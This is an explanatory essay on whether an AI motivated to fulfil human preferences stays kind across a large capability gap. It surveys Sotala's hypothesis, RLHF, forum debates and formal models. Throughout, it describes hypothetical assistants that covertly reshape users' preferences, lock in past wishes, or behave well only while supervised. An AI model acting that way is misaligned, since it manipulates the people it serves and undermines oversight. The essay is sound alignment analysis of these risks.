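# Does an AI That Fulfils Human Preferences Stay Good Once It Is More Capable Than Humans?

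## The hypothesis and the question it leaves open

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Much of the field describes those wants as preferences, which are comparisons between options, such as preferring tea to coffee. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "preference matching" for the resulting standard, under which an AI counts as aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can.

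An AI could meet that standard only because its developers watch it and correct its mistakes. Some researchers hope for a more reliable basis, an AI that models another being's preferences and values their fulfilment. This motive is called *preference fulfilment*. The *recipient* is the being whose preferences the AI tries to fulfil. The *overseer* is the person or system that judges the AI's behaviour and can correct it. Someone who chats with an AI assistant is often both.

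Some AI developers share this hope. Anthropic's constitution for its AI system Claude describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and expresses the hope that Claude has "warmth and care" for the people it deals with. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an essay about that approach, explains that caring is an important reason why people follow ethical norms when nobody enforces them, so an AI that cared about people might go on behaving well even after they had lost effective control of it. Control becomes harder as the *capability gap*, the degree to which an AI exceeds its overseers at the task they are judging, widens. Whether an AI that cares about people would stay good across a wide gap is a separate question from whether anyone can build one.

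### Sotala's hypothesis

The motive takes its name from Kaj Sotala's February 2023 essay *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, which starts with how people coordinate. When two people carry a table across a room, they usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Normally they choose the arrangement that keeps the total walking distance short. If one is a despot and the other a servant, the despot takes the nearer end and the servant walks further, and both still know what to do. Shoppers in a grocery store run the same kind of simulation when they predict how the clerk and the other customers would react to odd behaviour. These predictions don't require affection, since a servant who hates the despot still has to model his wishes to avoid punishment.

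In Sotala's account, caring adds one component to this machinery. He defines preference fulfilment as "a motivational drive that simulates the preferences of other people (or animals)" and attaches a positive reward to the thought of them getting what they prefer, and also to the thought of them existing at all. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream but has a friend who likes vanilla will want the friend to have vanilla. Even when the difference is deeper, a person who holds monogamy sacred can want a non-monogamous friend to keep living in the way that makes the friend happy.

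Sotala's most useful example is a friend who collected ball-jointed dolls. He has no particular interest in the dolls, but when he hears that she has a new one, he pictures her enjoying it, and this makes him happy. If she had lost interest in dolls, he would want to know, so that he could serve her actual preferences better. He takes this as a sign that the motive is *corrigible*, meaning open to correction by the people it serves.

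An earlier essay, *Niceness is Unnatural*, argued that human kindness depends on the particulars of our ancestral environment. Sotala agrees that this is true of the rules that determine when people feel kindness and when they feel envy, fear or hatred instead, but he argues that the underlying motive is simple. Infants show some desire to work out and satisfy what others want, and animals learn faster once they grasp that someone is training them and try to guess what the trainer intends.

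He concludes from this that progress in AI capability "might deliver most of the progress necessary for alignment". A system gets better at following instructions by getting better at simulating the people who give them, and once it can do that well, it has most of what preference fulfilment requires. He adds that an AI could even be more trustworthy than people. Rivalry and insecurity often suppress human kindness, but developers could make prediction plus caring an AI's only motive, perhaps with some curiosity to help it learn.

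The part of this argument about prediction has held up well. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum post, points out that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what their words meant or what they actually preferred, and that people now can. But prediction doesn't supply the extra component, since a good model of what someone wants is as useful to a swindler as to a friend. Several readers pressed Sotala on what the component is and how anyone would install it. He answered that he did not know which combination of design and reward would produce it, and that he meant the essay as a suggestion about where to look. His evidence is introspection and everyday observation, which is enough to make the motive plausible as a description of people. But almost all of that evidence comes from beings of roughly equal power who can tell each other when they have got something wrong.

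### The limits Sotala concedes

Sotala lists several difficulties, one of which is that people seem to model one another partly by reusing the machinery they use to model themselves. This works because human minds resemble each other, so an AI can't take the same shortcut. He does not think this is fatal, since language models simulate people decently despite having a very different architecture. He also points to autistic people who lacked an easy intuitive grasp of others, built explicit models of them, and ended up understanding them better than people who had never needed such models.

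A harder problem is that kindness sometimes means overriding what a person wants. Adults do this with young children and with people who are mentally ill, assuming that the person's future self would endorse the decision and be grateful for it. In effect they serve *idealised preferences*, what the person would want if better informed and more reflective. Sotala says many of the considerations involved depend on culture and don't seem to have objective answers. So kindness alone does not determine when an AI may overrule someone, and an AI far more capable than any adult could see all adults roughly as adults see children.

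People also often mispredict each other, even when they care. Sotala replies that someone who wants to fulfil another's preferences has a reason to welcome correction. Finally, he concedes that it may be easy to attach an AI to the preferences of one person or group, much as small children attach to the adults who raise them. Such an AI could impose that person's or group's values on everyone else, and those values might be malevolent or merely indifferent to outsiders.

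### How preferences become a training target

Economists and AI researchers usually represent preferences with numbers. If a person's preferences over outcomes meet certain consistency conditions, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees that a *utility function* can represent them. The function gives each outcome a number, and the person prefers whichever option has the higher number on average. AI researchers use something similar, a *reward function*, which gives a number to each outcome or action to represent what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which the same function R(s, a, s′) scores every step of taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. Training pushes the system towards behaviour that maximises the expected sum of these scores.

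Nobody can read a reward function out of a person's head, so researchers infer it from choices. Because people choose inconsistently, a common model allows for noise:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With β = 1 and two answers to choose from, the model predicts that a person picks the better one about 73% of the time if the utilities differ by one unit, and about 88% if they differ by two. Researchers also use the model in reverse, to estimate the utilities that would explain how often people pick each option.

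Developers of chatbots apply the idea in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human judgements, typically by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a second system that predicts the judgements as a score. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

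Lambert writes that one of the core intuitions behind RLHF is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is why ordinary people can help train a system that writes better than they do, but a wide enough capability gap could make the intuition false. He also notes that the answer people choose only has to look better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. RLHF therefore collects *approval*, the favourable judgement a person gives, but the outcome may not be what that person wants. An AI with Sotala's motive would care about the outcome. An AI that had only learned to win approval would behave the same way wherever people can judge outcomes accurately, so the two are hard to tell apart.

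Reinforcement learning also assumes that rewards are stable, Lambert writes, whereas "human preferences constantly drift throughout their experiences". In 2016, years before his essay, Sotala presented a workshop paper arguing that the standard notion of preference is insufficient as a definition of human values, according to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was then a research associate.

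### Three ways the good behaviour could fail

Suppose someone builds an AI with the motive Sotala describes, and it becomes far more capable than its overseers. Its good behaviour could still fail in three ways, which an example from Carroll and colleagues helps to distinguish. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger.

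Alice may simply have changed her mind. *Natural preference change* is change in what a person wants that would have happened without the AI, and it is common. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences shift with age, between generations, with hunger and scarcity, and with the passage of time alone, as when people plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller one once it is available. An AI that kept to Alice's old instructions could hold her to preferences she would otherwise have revised, which is called *lock-in*. Sotala's doll example suggests that preference fulfilment can handle the simple cases, since a friend who cares wants to hear about the change. But Alice foresaw her change of mind and asked the assistant to ignore it, so wanting her to get what she wants does not settle whether the assistant should follow her earlier instructions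 or her new ones.

In a second version of the story, the assistant causes the change. During training it has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than nagging her to eat vegetables. So it soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she ends up truly content. This is *induced preference change*, a change in what a person wants caused by the AI's actions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) studied it in software that picks videos and articles, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the incentive such a system has to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

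Sotala's definition allows an AI to satisfy people's preferences by changing them. The AI finds the thought of a person getting what they want rewarding, and it can bring that about by changing either the world or what the person wants. A weak AI has little ability to change what people want, but for a very capable one this may be easier than changing the world. Sotala acknowledged the danger in the discussion below his essay, where he mentioned an AI that modifies people's brains to make their preferences easier to satisfy. He suggested that true niceness would take into account that people often want their preferences to keep evolving. That is a sensible amendment, but it adds to the original motive and requires some way to tell whether a person's preferences are evolving or being steered. Calling a change induced only identifies its cause, and some induced changes are good, as when good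 teachers change what their pupils want.

In a third version, which goes beyond the original example, Alice's preferences stay exactly as they were. She still wants to be healthy, and the assistant now manages her diet, supplements and medication in ways that neither she nor her doctor can follow. She feels fine and approves, but she cannot judge whether the regime will damage her kidneys in twenty years, and she would approve either way. Sotala's reply about misprediction, that a caring AI welcomes correction, depends on somebody noticing the mistake. He also expected that "are humans happy with the outcome" would be a major criterion for any such process. That criterion works for ice cream and dolls, where the recipient is the best judge of the result, but much less well where the result is hidden, delayed or too complicated to assess. *Scalable oversight* is a family of methods that aim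 to address this problem by letting weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves.

These failures are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can make another worse. An AI that repeatedly asks people what they want will keep up with natural changes in their preferences, but it will also treat preferences it has produced as authoritative. Carroll and colleagues show that judging everything by the preferences a person had at some early date does not remove the incentive to influence them, because this standard can reward an AI for influence that keeps the person as they were, which is lock-in. Better methods of judging would help the Alice who cannot evaluate her treatment, but they would do less for the Alice who has come to love fast food, because she is right that she is satisfied. Kanwal and Tran make a similar point about the whole field. If success means satisfying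 the preferences people express, a system that has shaped those preferences can score as well as one that respects them.

### Two meanings of "different from humans"

The worry that preference fulfilment might not work for minds unlike ours covers two problems, one of which is about the AI. Sotala's evidence comes from humans, including infants, and from trained animals. All of them evolved, and most are social. An AI that models people in a quite different way might predict them well in familiar situations but badly in strange ones, or might never develop anything that corresponds to the caring component.

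The other test is about the recipient. Sotala's definition includes animals, and one could extend it to other AIs. A dog can show that it wants to go outside, but it cannot compare two plans for its medical care or complain about a policy that will affect it next year. A human has to judge on its behalf, so the recipient and the overseer are different beings. An AI could pass one of these tests and fail the other, for instance by understanding people very well through mechanisms nothing like a brain's while giving no weight to animals.

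Different parts of the problem need different kinds of evidence. Informal argument and philosophy can help work out what the motive implies and which of a person's successive preferences should count, but they can't show what an actual system will do. Formal models can be used to prove that a given objective rewards an AI for changing people. Experiments on people measure how much preferences move, with and without outside influence. Experiments that train models on human ratings, and tests in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system, provide evidence about the gap between approval and outcome. Observations of AI products in public use show how much of this already happens outside the laboratory, given the current gap in capability. Comparisons with animals and other non-human minds bear on both meanings of "different from humans", but evidence for one meaning may not apply to the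 other.

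## Arguments about whether kindness survives a large difference in power

One reader who replied to *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* thought Sotala had given good reasons to expect an AI of roughly human ability to be nice by default. But the reader doubted that this would hold for an AI with a large impact on the world, because niceness closely resembles some far more dangerous motives. These motives would lead to much the same behaviour as niceness in a weak agent, but not in a powerful one.

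### Two motives that resemble kindness

The reader described two such motives. An agent with *present pseudo-niceness* tries to fulfil whatever people want at each moment, regardless of how they came to want it. An agent with *future pseudo-niceness* tries to fulfil people's initial preferences forever. Both have counterparts in formal models of AIs that can change what people want.

Suppose Marta tells her AI assistant, which can search the web, send messages and manage her calendar, that she wants to learn the cello. A truly nice assistant finds her a teacher, a cheap instrument to rent and two free evenings a week. A present pseudo-nice assistant does the same, because Marta wants to play and it has no easy way to make her want something else. A future pseudo-nice assistant also does the same, because she has not yet had time to change her mind. Someone watching the assistant could not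 tell which of the three motives it had.

Now suppose the assistant is vastly more capable, can predict how Marta will react to anything it says, and chooses most of what she reads and hears. Learning the cello takes years and often disappoints people, so a present pseudo-nice assistant looks for a shortcut. Over a few months, it uses well-chosen remarks to turn her into someone who is delighted by three simple tunes, or who would rather listen to recordings, and she ends up more satisfied than most cellists.

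Suppose that Marta, at fifty, wants to play the cello, but left to herself would lose interest at fifty-five and take up gardening. A future pseudo-nice assistant, loyal to the wish she had at fifty, would foresee this change and prevent it, because she will practise more if she still loves the cello. A truly nice assistant would help her with the cello for as long as she cared about it, and then with the garden.

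The reader gave bleaker examples. Present pseudo-niceness could produce a world of people who value suffering for the glory of their overlord, and future pseudo-niceness could lock in all the terrible preferences people have today.

The objection matters for training because developers train an AI while it is still weak. If they reward it for treating people well, they reward all three motives equally. The reader argued that niceness comes naturally to agents of similar strength because many different values lead to it, and that far fewer do once one agent is much more powerful than the rest. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore evidence that it has one of many possible motives, only some of which would be safe in a stronger system.

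The motives can probably be told apart to some extent even in a weak agent. An assistant does not need superhuman abilities to soothe someone into giving up a diet, and recommendation software can already shift tastes a little. Overseers might catch present pseudo-niceness early if they looked for small acts of steering. Future pseudo-niceness would be harder to catch, since it shows only after people have had time to change. The reader also saw some hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for checking motives that behaviour does not reveal.

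In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked how an AI would tell someone doing an unpleasant thing that they will later be glad of from someone who has been brainwashed, or what it would do about the wishes of a person who is drunk. People handle such cases using a great deal of shared understanding that Sotala's definition leaves out.

### Sotala's reply

Sotala agreed that neither form of pseudo-niceness is true niceness. This objection led him to say that true niceness takes into account people's wish for their preferences to keep evolving. He added that people also often want to resolve painful contradictions between their preferences.

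The amendment fixes much of the problem of future pseudo-niceness. If Marta at fifty wants her tastes to be free to develop, then an assistant loyal to the wishes she has at fifty has to let her take up gardening. But the amendment works only for people who want this freedom, and many people don't want it for the things that matter most to them, such as a religious convert who may hope never to lose his faith.

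It does less to address present pseudo-niceness. Marta's wish to keep developing is one more preference, and an assistant that can change her taste in music can change this wish too, leaving her content to stay as she is. To rule that out, the AI would have to treat her wish as a limit on how it may influence her, rather than as another want to satisfy. Even then it could not avoid influencing her, since every choice it makes, including which teacher it picks, affects whether she sticks with the cello.

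Sotala also asked readers to imagine the kindest and wisest person they know becoming a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, and the most powerful being in the world. The change would also remove any evolved urge to exploit power and leave the person in a permanent state of love towards everybody. Sotala thought it at least plausible that such a person would remain truly nice. He concluded that an agent might stay motivated to be kind if it had started out about as powerful as everyone else, or if it simulated agents that had.

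Anyone who shares this intuition has some reason to think that true niceness and great power are compatible. But the reader had asked which motive training would produce, and Sotala's example starts with a person who already has the right one. We also know that this person is kind because we have watched them for years among people of similar power, and the reader considered that kind of evidence insufficient. Sotala said he had no strong reason to expect true niceness to arise automatically, but he hoped it could arise if people thought carefully about how to produce it.

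He also pointed out that nobody raises a child to adult intelligence and only then teaches it to care about others. Infants become attached to their caregivers while learning from them, so an AI might also acquire its concern for people along with its abilities. This would ease the worry that an AI might be too capable to accept a new motive by the time anyone tried to install it. It wouldn't make the three motives easier to tell apart, since they look most alike early in training.

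### Does power corrupt?

Another reader cited the saying that power corrupts. The reader argued that people model and accommodate each other because they benefit from it, and that the hypothesis fails in extreme cases, where an agent no longer benefits. The reader mentioned aintelope, a project that was trying to build a simulation to show at what level of capability this happens.

Sotala accepted that power corrupts people, but thought it does so by triggering a separate set of drives that evolved for exploiting it. The usual evolutionary explanation is that ancestors who used their status to get more mates and food left more descendants, even if they had sincerely meant to serve the group on their way up. An AI need not have these drives, and without them power would not corrupt it in this way.

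A third participant saw no need for special drives to explain unkindness, arguing that once people can get what they want without cooperating, they have no incentive to cooperate or to shape themselves into people who want to. The participant gave everyday examples of unkindness that doesn't look like a strategy for leaving more descendants. Some bosses are insufferable in ways that make them worse at their jobs. Other people are rude to waiters, or lose their temper at strangers in traffic, where they have no power over anyone but face little social pressure.

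Sotala objected that this assumes people place no intrinsic value on cooperating. The other participant replied that they can come to value it, but only by learning. Small children want to be warm and fed, and over the years they make many trades, such as caring a little about your things if you care a little about mine. Some people only pretend to make these trades, while others really change what they care about, enough to go cold and hungry for their families. This development stops when a person gains enough power to stop bargaining, and how they behave from then on depends on the trades they actually made. Someone who has faked them since childhood will still have childish goals, while someone who succeeded by becoming considerate will stay that way.

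Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes an experiment by the psychologist Dacher Keltner in which researchers offered a group five chocolate chip cookies. When only one was left, the people assigned to rate the others, who therefore felt they had more authority, were far more likely to take it. A hidden camera showed them eating with their mouths open and scattering crumbs. Later studies also found that people typically observe fewer social norms as they gain power. They may learn to ignore norms as they rise, but some may have risen because they were already willing to break them. Taking the last cookie fits both explanations. The crumbs fit the first slightly better, since it's hard to see how a powerful person benefits from eating messily. But these people had only trivial power over a plate of cookies, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that no one can stop.

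The two accounts raise different concerns for developers. If Sotala is right, they should avoid giving an AI the drives that make people abuse power. That may be hard, because developers don't write a trained model's drives by hand. Power is also useful for almost any goal, so a model could learn to seek it without inheriting that drive from ancestors. If the other participant is right, developers need to know whether cooperating during training changed what the AI cares about or only how it acts while people can still correct it.

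An AI with present pseudo-niceness could be immune to everything that corrupts powerful people and still fail in the way the first reader described. Marta's assistant undergoes neither form of corruption. It never becomes selfish, and it never stops caring whether she gets what she wants. But it gains new ways to bring that about, and some of them are terrible for her.

### Christiano and Habryka on kindness under reflection

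A similar argument followed a few months later in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares wrote that he would be delighted by a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in strange ways. But he argued that the wish for other beings to flourish on their own terms is a human value, and that an AI will not share this value just because the value is broad and generous.

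Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agreed that an AI wouldn't automatically have this value, but disputed that a misaligned AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all. Humans care a little about the preferences of weak agents, he argued, a motive he called kindness and defined as "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents". For example, we like how cows look, but we also want real cows to get what they want. He thought humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting weak agents, and a tiny amount of this concern would be enough for an AI to let people live. Whether an AI would have any such motive depends on its training and design. The part of the exchange about the capability gap concerns whether the motive, once present, would keep its meaning.

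Soares thought Christiano's definition of kindness covered too many different things. An AI might fit it by granting everyone's wishes, even if this left only the most careful people alive and well. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he could help some fish, he would rather spend the money fulfilling their preferences in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship, which is a human idea of what is good for fish.

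Christiano answered that ordinary people simply try something else if the creatures they are trying to help strongly dislike the help. He argued that respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, so an AI would not need to work out people's idealised preferences to avoid killing them.

Soares worried about a different case, in which the creatures' preferences are not very consistent, so they approve each change in turn and arrive somewhere they would have rejected if they had seen it from the start. He compared this to giving people power before wisdom, such as letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. Marta's move from the cello to the sofa follows the same pattern. Christiano's remedy requires the recipient to see what is happening and object to it, and a wide capability gap could leave the recipient unable to do either.

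Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, made a more radical objection. He thought an AI at about human level might share something like our concept of kindness, but he did not expect the concept to survive "cosmic levels of optimization pressure". An AI that thought about kindness for long enough might ask why it should favour beings who happen to exist now over all those who could exist. It might also decide that it should care about some idealised human, a standard that actual humans fall far short of. Habryka distrusted nearly every word in Christiano's definition, including "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences", and expected a much more capable mind to replace them with better concepts. He compared Christiano to someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky, when the reason is that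 those people no longer believe the gods exist, not that they have become cruel.

Christiano took this to be mostly a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for longer. He doubted that more reflection would lead humanity to eliminate 99% of its kindness towards existing beings. Most people are not impartial between those who are alive and those who could be created, and he saw no reason to think that every reflective mind would become impartial.

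One commenter in the thread loathes factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. This gives Habryka some support by showing that kindness towards existing animals can coexist with indifference to whether any will exist later. It doesn't show that the same person would kill the chickens alive today, which Christiano denied.

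Another participant argued that a kind AI would protect its own kindness. An agent won't go through with self-improvement if it can predict that the result will horrify it, so an AI with any kindness at the outset would steer towards something recognisably kind at the end. Habryka replied that the AI might not find the process horrifying as it went through it. He mentioned people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, who had concluded that only pleasure and suffering matter and were not troubled by the reasoning that led them there, although it horrified him. An AI might be just as comfortable with its conclusions about what kindness requires.

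This is a good reply to the claim that kindness protects itself, but it assumes that the AI refines the concept on its own. Another commenter asked why someone who cares about an alien's preferences could not also care about how the alien would reflect on them. On this view, doing right by a person means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me". Sotala's feelings about his friend's dolls work this way, since he wants to ask her whether she still likes them. An AI with this motive would still have to check its conclusions with the people concerned, however often it revised its theories about minds. Its success would then depend on whether their answers remained informative, which is the problem raised by Soares's example of creatures who approved every step.

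The debate made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that a misaligned AI would keep humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. This nearly satisfied Christiano, who had only been disputing that everyone would die, but Sotala's hope requires much more than human survival. Christiano found it plausible that an AI would care what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with what humans want.

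### Carlsmith on niceness and boundaries

If maximising the fulfilment of preferences has such odd results, kindness may consist of something else. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a key feature of niceness as responding directly to the preferences of the agents one is dealing with. If aliens do not want to die, that in itself is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons can outweigh it. He rejects the extreme version, in which an agent has no values of its own and acts only on everyone else's preferences. Such an agent would have to give weight to the preferences of sadists, for example.

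Carlsmith thinks niceness also involves respecting boundaries. He imagines a cultural group whose members are kind and law-abiding but spend all their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours may find this a waste, and someone who wanted to maximise the total good in the world might want to put the money to better use. The liberal response is to leave the group alone, because what they do in their own garages is their own business. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly their own.

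This account gives a clearer reason to reject what the pseudo-nice assistants do. If Marta's tastes belong to her, an assistant that changes them without her agreement has crossed a boundary, however satisfied she ends up. A rule against doing so restricts the means the assistant may use, so it does not require a perfect description of what she wants. It also covers the assistant that keeps her loyal to the cello.

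It is hard to say where the boundary lies when the nicer party is also the more persuasive one. Carlsmith admits that such an ethic faces many ambiguous cases, and that people disagree about how much of a child's life a parent should control. Another commenter under Soares's post suggested a simpler policy for anyone afraid of ruining an alien's preferences, which is to leave the aliens alone and give them neither power nor wisdom. This may be a sensible fallback for an alien planet, but an assistant that talks to Marta every day can't follow it, because it can only be useful to her by affecting her life.

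Carlsmith doesn't claim that AIs will be nice in this way, or that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same norms. He draws on human traditions of tolerance, which developed among people who could complain, leave or fight back when treated badly. The dispute over whether power corrupts left open whether similar norms would guide an agent that faces no such pressure.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on partial caring

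Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against the hope that a partly kind AI would still leave humanity with a partly good future. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily "95 percent nice". It may act that way for many different reasons, and some of them will lead to quite different behaviour once it has more options.

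They distinguish an AI that has all of our values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of our values. The first might set aside a small part of the universe where people could live well. The second can ruin everything because of the values it lacks. For example, a superintelligence that shared every human value except our liking for novelty would repeat the same best day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but use it to show how much can depend on one missing value.

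An AI's values also affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the power. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

An AI could interpret even a simple-sounding goal such as "free people getting what they want" in many ways. It might grant every wish, including an eventual wish for humanity to end. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, which would be a false kindness to a whole civilisation. It might let people change but steer them in the direction it prefers. Or it might count nearly all living things equally as people and build an ideal world for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

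Christiano's simple remedy would prevent several of these outcomes. People would object loudly to unlimited wishes or to a paradise for worms, and an AI that listened to them would stop. An AI's influence on people's preferences is harder to deal with, because the people it has influenced may not object.

Listing the versions of caring one can imagine also doesn't show how likely each one is. The critics of Sotala's definition have shown that a motive permits a bad outcome, since one coherent example is enough for that. To show that the outcome is probable, they would need to know how often training produces each version. Training might favour the version people intend, since developers select for behaviour that people like, or it might favour something that resembles it only under supervision. Christiano's optimism also rests on limited evidence, because he reasons from humans, the one intelligent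 species whose kindness we can observe, and a single case leaves plenty of room for disagreement about the next. The probabilities that both sides quote are personal judgements.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept, in support of Sotala's case, that nobody would have to list every human value and give each a weight. In principle, an AI's goal could instead refer indirectly to people and to whatever they are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. Preference fulfilment is a goal of this type. They consider building such an AI far beyond today's training methods, and expect that even this goal would depend on getting many concepts right, such as which beings count as humanity. In practice, they think it is much more important that an AI lets people correct it after they discover a mistake, even when the correction will greatly change what it does next. They expect willingness to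 be corrected to become harder to maintain as the AI grows more capable, whereas Sotala expected it to come with caring about people.

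## Formal models of an AI that can change what people want

The dispute over kindness and power relied on imagined cases, such as an assistant that makes its user easy to please. Formal models let researchers define such cases precisely enough to prove which behaviour would score best. These proofs don't establish what a trained system will do, because training may not find that behaviour.

### Preferences that can change

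The standard set-up in reinforcement learning is called a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the AI can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a single reward function that applies at every step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the *horizon*.

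Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people who change. In their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, the person has a *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers everything in them that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from cognitive state θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a. One action can therefore change both the world and the person. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

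Each of these functions scores every possible step, including steps the AI takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person can have a view about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk, and they may see the same drink differently once they are drunk.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. This can't happen if the person has only one reward function, because whichever policy maximises it is best. Preference fulfilment depends on stable preferences in the sense that "do what this person wants" may have no definite meaning if the person's reward function can change.

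However, a change in preferences creates ambiguity only when the different reward functions favour different policies. For example, a patient may rate everything lower on a gloomy day than on a cheerful one, but if they want the same treatment on both days, there is no ambiguity about which treatment to give.

Designers can treat the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and score both with a single function, but if an action changes the cognitive state from θ to θ′, they still have to decide which of the two to judge the action by. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers choose a rule for scoring whole histories, they can always rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary process with one fixed reward function. That function contains the designers' decision about which of the person's successive selves should count.

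### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his natural state if the AI stops showing them. In his natural state, Bob doesn't want the AI to show him the videos at any time, including times when he is a conspiracy theorist. Once the videos have changed him, he wants the AI to show them all the time, even when he is back in his natural state.

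| Who gives the score | AI shows the videos | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a twin example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical.

Suppose the AI tries to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first video loses 100 points, because natural Bob scores it. Each later video adds 100, because influenced Bob scores those. Over n steps, showing the videos earns 100(n − 2) points and doing nothing earns 10n. Doing nothing leads 20 to 0 after two steps, but the videos lead 100 to 30 after three and 800 to 100 after ten. If natural Bob gave no points for being left alone, the videos would still take the lead at the third step.

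One could object that natural Bob's score is too mild. If he knew the first video would lead to many more, he might rate it at minus a million. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his scores to protect the life he now enjoys, and the two would keep responding to each other with more extreme scores forever. Adding up their scores also assumes a point has the same value for both of them, which philosophers dispute.

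Most people would probably want the AI to leave Bob alone. In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even on days when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would now favour the nudge. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right behaviour, because any rule that uses only these numbers and leaves Bob alone will also not nudge Diana.

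### Eight objectives

An objective has to specify whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and a second example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show how they differ. Derek wants to become a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. On his own, he never tries. His AI can encourage him, but once he is a poet he will dislike the life.

In the table below, R(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the AI's step at time t. The person starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at time t, and ends in θₙ after n steps. N(θ, t) is the probability that they would be in θ at time t if the AI did nothing, and φ is a cognitive state chosen by the designers. V(θ) is the total score that a person in θ would expect to give the AI's policy, and V₀(θ) is the total they would expect to give a policy of doing nothing. Sums run over all the steps,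 and the AI maximises their expected value. Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | Bob's AI | Derek's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | highest Σ R(θₜ, t) | shows the videos | leaves him alone |
| Final reward | highest Σ R(θₙ, t) | shows the videos | encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | highest Σ R(θ₀, t) | leaves him alone | encourages him |
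| Natural shifts reward | highest Σ N(θ, t) · R(θ, t), summed over every θ as well | leaves him alone | encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | highest Σ R(θₜ, t) among policies that don't alter how θ develops | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | highest R(θₜ, t) for the present step only | leaves him alone | encourages him |
| Privileged reward | highest Σ R(φ, t) | depends on φ | depends on φ |
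| ParetoUD | V(θ) ≥ V₀(θ) for every θ, with no such policy better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

*Real-time reward* scores an AI by the person's judgement at each moment, which matches present pseudo-niceness. As Bob's case shows, it rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy.

It can also override a person whose successive selves all agree. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person's ordinary self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their influenced self scores the same options at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone at every step. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore interferes, because the influenced self gives both options higher scores.

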